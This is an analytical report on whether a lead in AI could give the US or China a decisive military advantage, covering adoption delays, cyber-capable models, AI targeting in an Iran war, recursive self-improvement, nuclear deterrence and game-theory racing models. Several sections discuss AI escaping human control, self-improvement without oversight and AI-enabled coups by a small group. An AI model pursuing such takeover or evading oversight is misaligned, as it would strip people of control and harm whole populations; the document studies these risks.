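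Electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. It needed new wiring, machines and factory layouts, while a customer can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. AI can already write much of the code that connects it to a company's other software, which should shorten the delay in adoption. Armies will still have to retrain officers, clean up their data and decide whom to hold responsible for mistakes.

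A government can put invention and adoption into one calculation. Measured in months:

lead in use = lead in invention + rival's adoption time − own adoption time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead in models, but the American army takes 24 months to put a new model to work and the Chinese army takes 12. China is then four months ahead in the field (8 + 12 − 24 = −4). If America cut its adoption time to 15 months, it would be five months ahead, even if its companies trained models no sooner. Hegseth's order to put new models in military hands within 30 days is meant to shorten this delay. It may do so, but the military will need more time to put the models to use after receiving them, and some of the time he wants to save is needed for testing.

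### What new weapons demand of an army

According to Horowitz, whether a force adopts an invention depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. Nuclear weapons need a great deal of money but fairly little reorganisation, so at first they widened the gap between the great powers and everyone else. Carrier warfare needs a great deal of both, so most navies have never attempted it and have instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink other countries' carriers.

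The early history of carriers also fits his theory, since Britain invented them but lost its lead at the adoption stage. It completed the first ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but from that year until 1939 its air force, not its navy, controlled most of its naval aircraft. Japan and the United States kept naval aviation under their admirals, and Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

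Horowitz also tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups, to see whether older and more rigid ones were slower to take up suicide bombing. His critics are more convincing on this test. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), Gilli and Gilli point out that he measured a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had broken up long before, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. They add that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it was already famous. His numbers therefore can't separate groups that were unable to adopt suicide bombing from groups that didn't want to. Gilli and Gilli still accept that organisation limits the spread of new weapons, and found this in their own research on drones.

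Horowitz and Ding partly disagree about AI. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might narrow the gap between America and other countries, because companies develop it for sale and its methods spread easily. He allowed for exceptions, such as AI that only armies develop or that needs more compute than most countries can afford. The high cost of frontier models makes the second exception more important than it was in 2018. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one generator did not electrify an army, and that countries with strong industries will keep pulling ahead. On either view, an army gains little from having a model first if it can't reorganise around it.

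### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how a short lead in AI can be used for defence. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and judged it too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

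Claude Mythos Preview did have a lead in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In one of the British government's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise found that the largest improvement was in attacks with many steps.

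Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that used it, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its volunteer maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

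The model more clearly saved its users time. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that Mythos Preview scanned code much faster and helped experts weed out false alarms. Both companies sell security products, so they have reasons to praise it, but Epoch AI also found that there were fewer false alarms.

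How long the lead lasted depends on the rival:

| Rival | When it caught up | Time after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on early outside tests | mid-May 2026 | about five weeks |
| Moonshot, as a paid service | October 23, 2026 | about six and a half months |
| Moonshot, as free weights | November 4, 2026 | about seven months |

The lead in the first row may be too short. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits in outside tests. Epoch AI later found Mythos Preview well ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5, and explained that some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The other two rows are based on AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor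 to Mythos Preview.

American defenders therefore had perhaps half a year before anyone could buy a comparable Chinese model. Some of that advantage could last, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the rival catches up. How much they repaired is less clear, because Epoch AI counted recorded flaws, not repairs. A repair also protects only the people who install it. China shared in the gain, since a safer web browser protects its Chinese users too.

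This is good evidence that a lead gives a developer time to be careful, but weaker evidence for acceleration, because the benefit depended on Anthropic withholding the model from general release. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders.

### Maven in the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video. Palantir, an American software company, now supplies a version that shows satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports on one screen, suggests targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army unit using it could handle targets with 20 people about as efficiently as the American headquarters in the 2003 invasion of Iraq did with some 2,000.

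The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). By then, nine years after the project began, American forces had adopted the system and could use it at scale. The total doesn't show how many of those targets they could have struck without Maven, since planners normally prepare target lists long before a war. The strikes are also weak evidence about a war with China, which has much stronger air defences than Iran and military AI of its own.

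Speed also did not ensure that the targets were correct. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports described by Newsweek, American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said that month that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

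By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so outsiders cannot say how much AI contributed. Everyone who has spoken has an interest in the answer, including officials who may prefer to blame a machine or a colleague for their own decisions. The explanations are also compatible. If a database still lists a building as military after it has become a school, a faster system will bring that mistake to an officer sooner, and an officer with hundreds of other targets to approve has less time to notice it. No public evidence connects Hegseth's January memo on speed to Minab, but people in a hurry tend to skip steps like checking the age of the intelligence on a target.

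## Whether advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage

Past leads paid off slowly because people had to produce the weapons, reorganise their armies and persuade a rival to give way. People who expect more from AI answer that it could speed up all of this work, including the research behind the next AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Leopold Aschenbrenner applied it to China in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). At its strongest, the case has five steps:

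1. AI takes over most of the research that improves AI.
2. Each improved model does that research better, so progress accelerates. This process is recursive self-improvement.
3. The country that gets there first pulls away, and a gap of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability.
4. The leader sets millions of copies to work on science and engineering, and its economy outgrows every rival's.
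5. It builds weapons that no rival can resist, even a rival with nuclear weapons.

The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He put the second step in a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power grows with each improvement, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows as fast.

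Bostrom thought the outcome depended on how long AI took to go from human ability to superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably complete the transition before a second one began it. If it took many years, several projects could advance together, and if it took months, either could happen. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far more modern weapons beat Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, though America's current lead in models is shorter than that.

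### AI that does AI research

There is now evidence for the first step. In October 2026 METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

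If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the amount of research work by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase roughly as follows:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now advance three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ = 2).
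- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of the work. Three times the progress then takes nine times the work.
- Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much in all.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from AI at about twelve times. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that is no reason to trust the self-reports more.

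OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models do this. The measure is log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. Testers take text the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each actual next piece, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score is better. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual next piece a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

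Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The timing fits recursive self-improvement, but the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another explanation that also fits. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and it may have solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then caught up on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this some support, noting that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

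Other measures of ability show no matching break in 2026. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use the text they write while working (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Anthropic's speed-up may also have another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models such as o1 and AI could do little research. Commenting on METR's assessment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up should not be the same change arriving a year late. The question is reasonable, but METR's assessors saw evidence that isn't public and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

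Ramez Naam, a more general sceptic, compares forecasts with what AI does in daily work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, an extrapolation from METR's tests gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured (Naam 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). AI clearly does worse on messy work than on tests. But it can greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against full automation next year than against the speed-up that METR found.

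### Whether the improvement feeds on itself

AI could speed up AI research without causing progress to keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. The second claim is true only if a better model does much more research work, the extra work produces results even if compute grows no faster, and those results improve the next model enough to repeat the cycle.

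Davidson, of the research group Forethought, finds the first of these links much stronger than he had thought but is less sure of the second. Anthropic's progress doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra research work is nearly useless without extra chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could still cap the pace at several times today's. METR saw no sign that such a bottleneck would arise in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable".

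Some algorithms also improve results only in very large training runs, so researchers with the same hardware could not find or use them just by thinking harder. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects it would probably slow such an explosion only slightly, given how he thinks companies measure their progress.

Whether returns diminish matters greatly to the third step, the widening gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's first doubling of ability takes six months, and that a follower goes through the same process three or twelve months later. Eighteen months after the leader starts, its advantage is:

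| Each doubling takes | Leader's advantage, 3 months ahead | Leader's advantage, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the one before | 6 times | 45 times |
| The same time | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 30% more time | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |

Only the top row looks like the beginning of dominance. In that row the doublings would become infinitely fast by month 20, which is impossible, so something must slow them before then. If progress hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it three or twelve months after the leader, and the gap would be enormous for a while and then close. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something permanent before the follower caught up.

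The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Spies could pass on the leader's discoveries, since the most valuable ones in this phase might be short descriptions of better algorithms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that rivals could steal or otherwise learn about even advances that a company has found but not yet used. However, the leader may have far more compute, which would let it run more of the AIs doing the research. Defenders of the race argument are right that America's advantage in chips would matter more in this phase than it does now.

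### From a better model to a stronger country

A country whose AI is one step behind can still repair its software, run its factories and fly its drones. A small lead would be decisive only if some level of ability gave a large advantage over the level just below it. The best candidate is the ability to do research with no human help. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few percent therefore speeds up research more than automating everything before it, and the first country to do so could pull far ahead of one that has almost managed it. Chips and experiments would still take time, so the actual gain would be smaller.

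Turning research into power takes longer. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that someone must find the minerals for those drones, manufacture the parts, supply the energy and move the finished aircraft to the front. This weakens the fear of a Chinese lead in models, but weakens the hope of American dominance even more, because China has more factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American ones about 34,000.

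In the greatest industrial mobilisation in American history, factories raised annual production of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling it about once a year. Suppose that China makes three times as many drones as America and doubles its output every year, while AI helps America double its output every six months. America would need about 19 months just to match China's output.

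Those who expect a decisive advantage can reply that the leading country would not have to start with factories. Better software could break into enemy networks, make existing missiles more accurate, or run a war with the weapons already in stock. It could also design robots that build more robots, and direct ordinary workers step by step. These are serious possibilities. Breaking into networks requires only computers, and a large cyber advantage might cripple an unprepared country. But an attacker can seldom be sure how much of a network it has disabled, or for how long, and the country under attack can disconnect its most important systems.

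Even vast superiority may not let one country control another. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where America was much stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These examples are imperfect because America fought with limited aims and limited patience, and chose not to use all its power. But a leader willing to use all of a country's power could dominate others only by causing deaths on a scale that few voters who want to "win the AI race" have in mind.

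### Nuclear weapons

China could refuse almost any American demand as long as it could still destroy American cities after a surprise attack by the United States. Nuclear states keep that ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. To dominate a nuclear state, the country leading in AI would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of these weapons at once.

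Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles on land. In a partial precedent, the US Navy tracked many Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles, which its submarines could fire from waters close to home, where its navy protected them. AI would extract more information from such sensors, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance.

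The Gulf War suggests that mobile launchers are hard to find and destroy from the air. Coalition aircraft made more than a thousand strikes on targets linked to Iraq's Scud missiles, but an official American survey later could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Satellites and drones are much better now, but searching China would mean covering a much larger area than western Iraq.

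The side hiding its launchers also has an advantage, because the attacker has to destroy all of them. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100 launchers in a force of that size, and a 5% chance of destroying all 300 in a larger one. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, those figures rise to 90% and 74%. A single Chinese submarine that escaped could carry a dozen missiles. An attack on the command network might avoid this problem by stopping every launch at once, but no leader could rehearse it against the real system. A president would have to risk American cities on the prediction of an AI whose reasoning nobody could fully check.

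China could also respond before the attack was ready. It could build more missiles, prepare to launch as soon as its radars detected an attack, or let junior commanders fire if they lost contact with Beijing. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. These measures cost far less than finding every submarine, and they make accidental war more likely. So AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and make everyone less safe without giving any country dominance.

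### Sabotage and preventive war

A rival that believes AI could give the leader a decisive advantage has a reason to act before the leader gets it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. America would struggle to make that promise credible while its politicians describe dominance as the goal. Mateusz adds that even a state that expects to win the race might strike to remove the remaining chance of losing.

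Mateusz also discusses an argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that racing defeats its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Those assumptions also imply that China would try to stop America from building it first, because Chinese leaders who understood the advantage well enough to race for it would probably also see reason to sabotage a rival that was about to win.

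In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang leads AI at Meta. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They can begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states were already in this situation because large data centres are so vulnerable. They wanted states to spell out how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They opposed an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

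The proposal explains the danger of a race better than it would prevent one. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project would have to guess how close the project was to a dangerous level, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Satellite photographs would not show an advance in algorithms. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran's uranium enrichment soon recovered. And a government whose data centres have been attacked may not believe that its enemy intended only to restore the balance.

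Governments often decide against preventive attacks. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about helping. Moscow was not interested, President Johnson decided against attacking alone, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. This gives some reassurance to people who favor racing, but a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to put America under Chinese control. Believers in a decisive advantage say AI could give the winner that kind of control over the loser. If Chinese leaders believed that America was about to become unbeatable, they would therefore have a stronger reason to strike, even if they were wrong.

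### A year of supremacy

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks what America would do if it reached superintelligence a year before China, without losing control of it or starting a war. America could hack Chinese AI projects to keep them from catching up, or press the United Nations to ban rival systems and bomb Chinese data centres to enforce the ban. Either would be an act of war or close to one. America could instead buy China off by sharing the technology, or do nothing except enjoy growth of 10% a year, but both would let China catch up.

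Branwen also asks who would make the choice. An adviser who plans on a firm ultimatum to Beijing has to expect the president of the day to issue it, and Congress, the allies and the AI companies to go along. Truman's government had an atomic monopoly for four years and never used it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

Defenders of seeking a lead have more modest plans than conquest. Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, then share AI's benefits with more and more countries that support its strategy, until holding out looks unattractive. The leading country could also spend the year on defence, by repairing software, hardening power grids and testing its own systems, or offer a treaty while its bargaining position was strong. These are sensible uses of a lead, but none requires world domination, and a treaty offered by a country that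 could soon disarm its rival might look like an ultimatum. Branwen anticipates the reply that the AI will devise a plan, and answers that the plan would be useless if the country's leaders weren't willing to carry it out.

### Who would hold the power

People who fear Chinese control mainly fear that it would last. Dictatorships have often ended because a ruler died, an economy failed or soldiers refused to shoot. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent the troops without him, but his refusal showed that a regime has to keep persuading people to obey. A regime with AI police and soldiers would not need to persuade them, and it could use AI to read every message in the country. China already censors the internet and has used mass surveillance against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and in 2018 it abolished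 presidential term limits. A decisive advantage would allow its leaders to extend this kind of rule to people who now live outside it.

America has elections, independent courts and a free press, which make lasting tyranny less likely there. Its defenders can add that it did not try to conquer the world when it alone had atomic bombs, and that it helped rebuild Germany and Japan. But it had few bombs then, and its generals did not expect them to win a war alone, so this record is weaker evidence of how a president would behave with an army that never refused an order. The checks on American power also depend on people, such as officials who resign and officers who reject unlawful commands. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group in a democracy could take power if advanced AI was loyal to the group's leaders or if they alone had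 access to the best systems.

That group might be inside a company. Outsiders have weak control over AI companies, and at times so do the companies' own boards. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. If a government took over a leading company to prevent private abuse, it would give the same power to whoever held office. It would therefore matter a great deal whether American safeguards applied to the AI itself, for example through rules against giving it secret loyalties and a right for Congress and the courts to inspect how officials use it.

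It is also possible that nobody would control the AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that because of uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Yet recursive self-improvement is supposed to make a lead decisive, and human oversight is one of the things that slow it down. Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon once China has it. The essay is somewhat more consistent than that, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too. Still, which country has the most advanced AI matters only if the people running it can control it.

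Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hurrying raises America's chance of being first from 70% to 80%, and lowers the chance that the first superintelligence obeys its developers from 80% to 70%, whoever they are:

| Outcome | Steady pace | Hurried pace |
|---|---|---|
| America in control | 56% | 56% |
| China in control | 24% | 14% |
| Nobody in control | 20% | 30% |

In this example, hurrying lowers the risk of Chinese control but raises the risk that nobody is in control by the same amount, so American control is no more likely. That is a good trade only if Chinese rule would be worse than a superintelligence that no one controls. Many people would rather live under Chinese rule and hope for change.

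Defenders of acceleration can answer that China might be more careless than the United States, so an American victory would also make it more likely that AI stays under control. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories do pay less attention to loss of control. Officials in a one-party state may also hide bad news, as the police in Wuhan did in January 2020 when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. But the Communist Party is unusually determined to let nothing rival its power, which might make it quicker to shut down a dangerous system. The evidence slightly favours the American companies, but only if they keep their safeguards, which hurrying puts at risk.

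### Short leads and long ones

For AI to give one country a decisive advantage, AI self-improvement must accelerate, the country's lead must survive copying and theft, industry or software must turn that lead into military power in time, and nuclear retaliation must fail. If each of these had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But a strong enough intelligence explosion would make every later step easier, so they are not independent. The true figure could be much higher, though it does not reach the near-certainty politicians express when they talk about whoever "wins" AI.

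A lead of about three months is unlikely to give one country a decisive advantage. That is too short a time to build a new arsenal, and a rival that learns of a breakthrough may soon match it. A short lead could still be decisive if AI capabilities jumped suddenly at full automation, or if a cyberattack worked on the first day. But anyone who relies on these scenarios is also predicting a process too fast for people to supervise, and has to accept a high risk of losing control.

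A longer lead, of a year or more, could give a country far better science, stronger cyber weapons and much more bargaining power if self-improvement accelerates. The danger of China holding such a lead is worth taking seriously. It is still doubtful that the leader would have power over a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival needs only a few surviving missiles to retaliate. A long lead would also give the rival more time to recognize the threat and more reason to stop it. These conclusions would change if the lead, measured in months, starts to widen while AI does most of the research, or if navies begin to find each other's missile submarines reliably.

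## When racing is the rational choice

A government rarely knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive or what its rival will do, but it still has to choose how fast to go. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest games, two players each have two options, and each player's payoff is a number measuring how good a result is for that player. Here "racing" means putting speed ahead of safety to reach AGI or superintelligence first, and "holding back" means not doing so.

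### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing, which they reject, with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3 each | America 0, China 4 |
| **America races** | America 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is America's best choice whatever China does. Chinese officials can reason in the same way, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

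Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if neither confessed than if both did. If both countries are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. This makes racing by both a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no player can improve for themselves by changing only their own choice.

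The situation is a dilemma only because both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Someone who thinks faster AI is good for everyone might value a joint race at 3.5. Both countries would then race and be glad they did, but that person's case for accelerating would not depend on China.

Critics often reply that a race would be dangerous, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1. This change alone doesn't affect the choice, because racing still yields 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. Both countries therefore still race, but end up worse off than they would with the original payoffs.

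The danger changes America's choice only if a joint race becomes worse for it than holding back while China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this in a footnote, since human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a joint race were worth −1 to each side, America should hold back when China races and race when China holds back. This is the game of chicken. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will race regardless, so a government in this position has a reason to exaggerate its determination.

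### When both sides would rather hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They say that racing is then no longer dominant. But on their numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, since its payoff is the same if China holds back and higher if China races. A government with any doubt that China would hold back would still race.

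Their last change, the one that matters, raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would make it safer. America then does best to hold back if China does (5 against 3), and to race if China races (1 against 0). This is a trust game, or stag hunt, with two Nash equilibria. Both countries prefer the one in which they both hold back, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

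Joint restraint doesn't have to be worth as much as 5. It only has to be worth more than racing alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

holding back = 3p

racing = 2.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 1.5p

Holding back is better when 3p is greater than 1 + 1.5p, that is, when p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 60% should race, even though it would prefer that both sides held back.

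The trust that a government needs varies with the payoffs:

| Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival will is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never high enough |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | above 91% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | above 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | above 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 33% |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 0 | anything at all |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of their payoffs, not the sizes. The order is enough to identify the game, but not to determine how much trust it requires. The four trust games in this table have the same order, and the trust required ranges from 33% to 91%. The table also shows that the danger of a joint race matters more once the game is a trust game. Halving the payoff for a joint race, from 1 to 0.5, cuts the required trust from 67% to 50%.

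In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest argument that a state does worse by racing alone than by joint restraint. One reason they give is that a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't detect the project, or expected to win themselves, and in that last case its own victory would be in doubt. They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, and that whoever controlled it could override elected institutions at home.

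This is a good objection to people who expect superintelligence to decide everything, because the dangers grow with the size of the prize. It is weaker against Prasad and Welch, who want America to stay ahead in a race without a finish line. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put that risk at 1%, and thought it could deter an attack, might accept their reasoning and still prefer to race alone.

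Politicians who describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma are assuming the payoffs, because a verbal description of a risk usually fits more than one game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of the risks as involving several parties with their own aims, and matched each of those to three games on average. This result is only suggestive, because it depends on one model's classifications.

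### How much safety to give up

Real governments and companies can also give up some safety without giving up all of it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team starts with a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", which runs from 0 for teams that don't mind who wins to 1 for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

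If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can work out how careful to be. Call its safety s. A laggard that wants to overtake must cut its own safety to just below s minus the lead, so overtaking is worth about s − lead. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

s is no greater than lead ÷ enmity.

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.25. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of 0.5. When two teams are tied, neither takes any precautions.

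In this model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which supports the claim that a lead leaves room for care. But the model also assumes that capability is a matter of luck and that a team can go faster only by being less safe, so a lead gained by dropping precautions would not make a country any safer.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about capabilities. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

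| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

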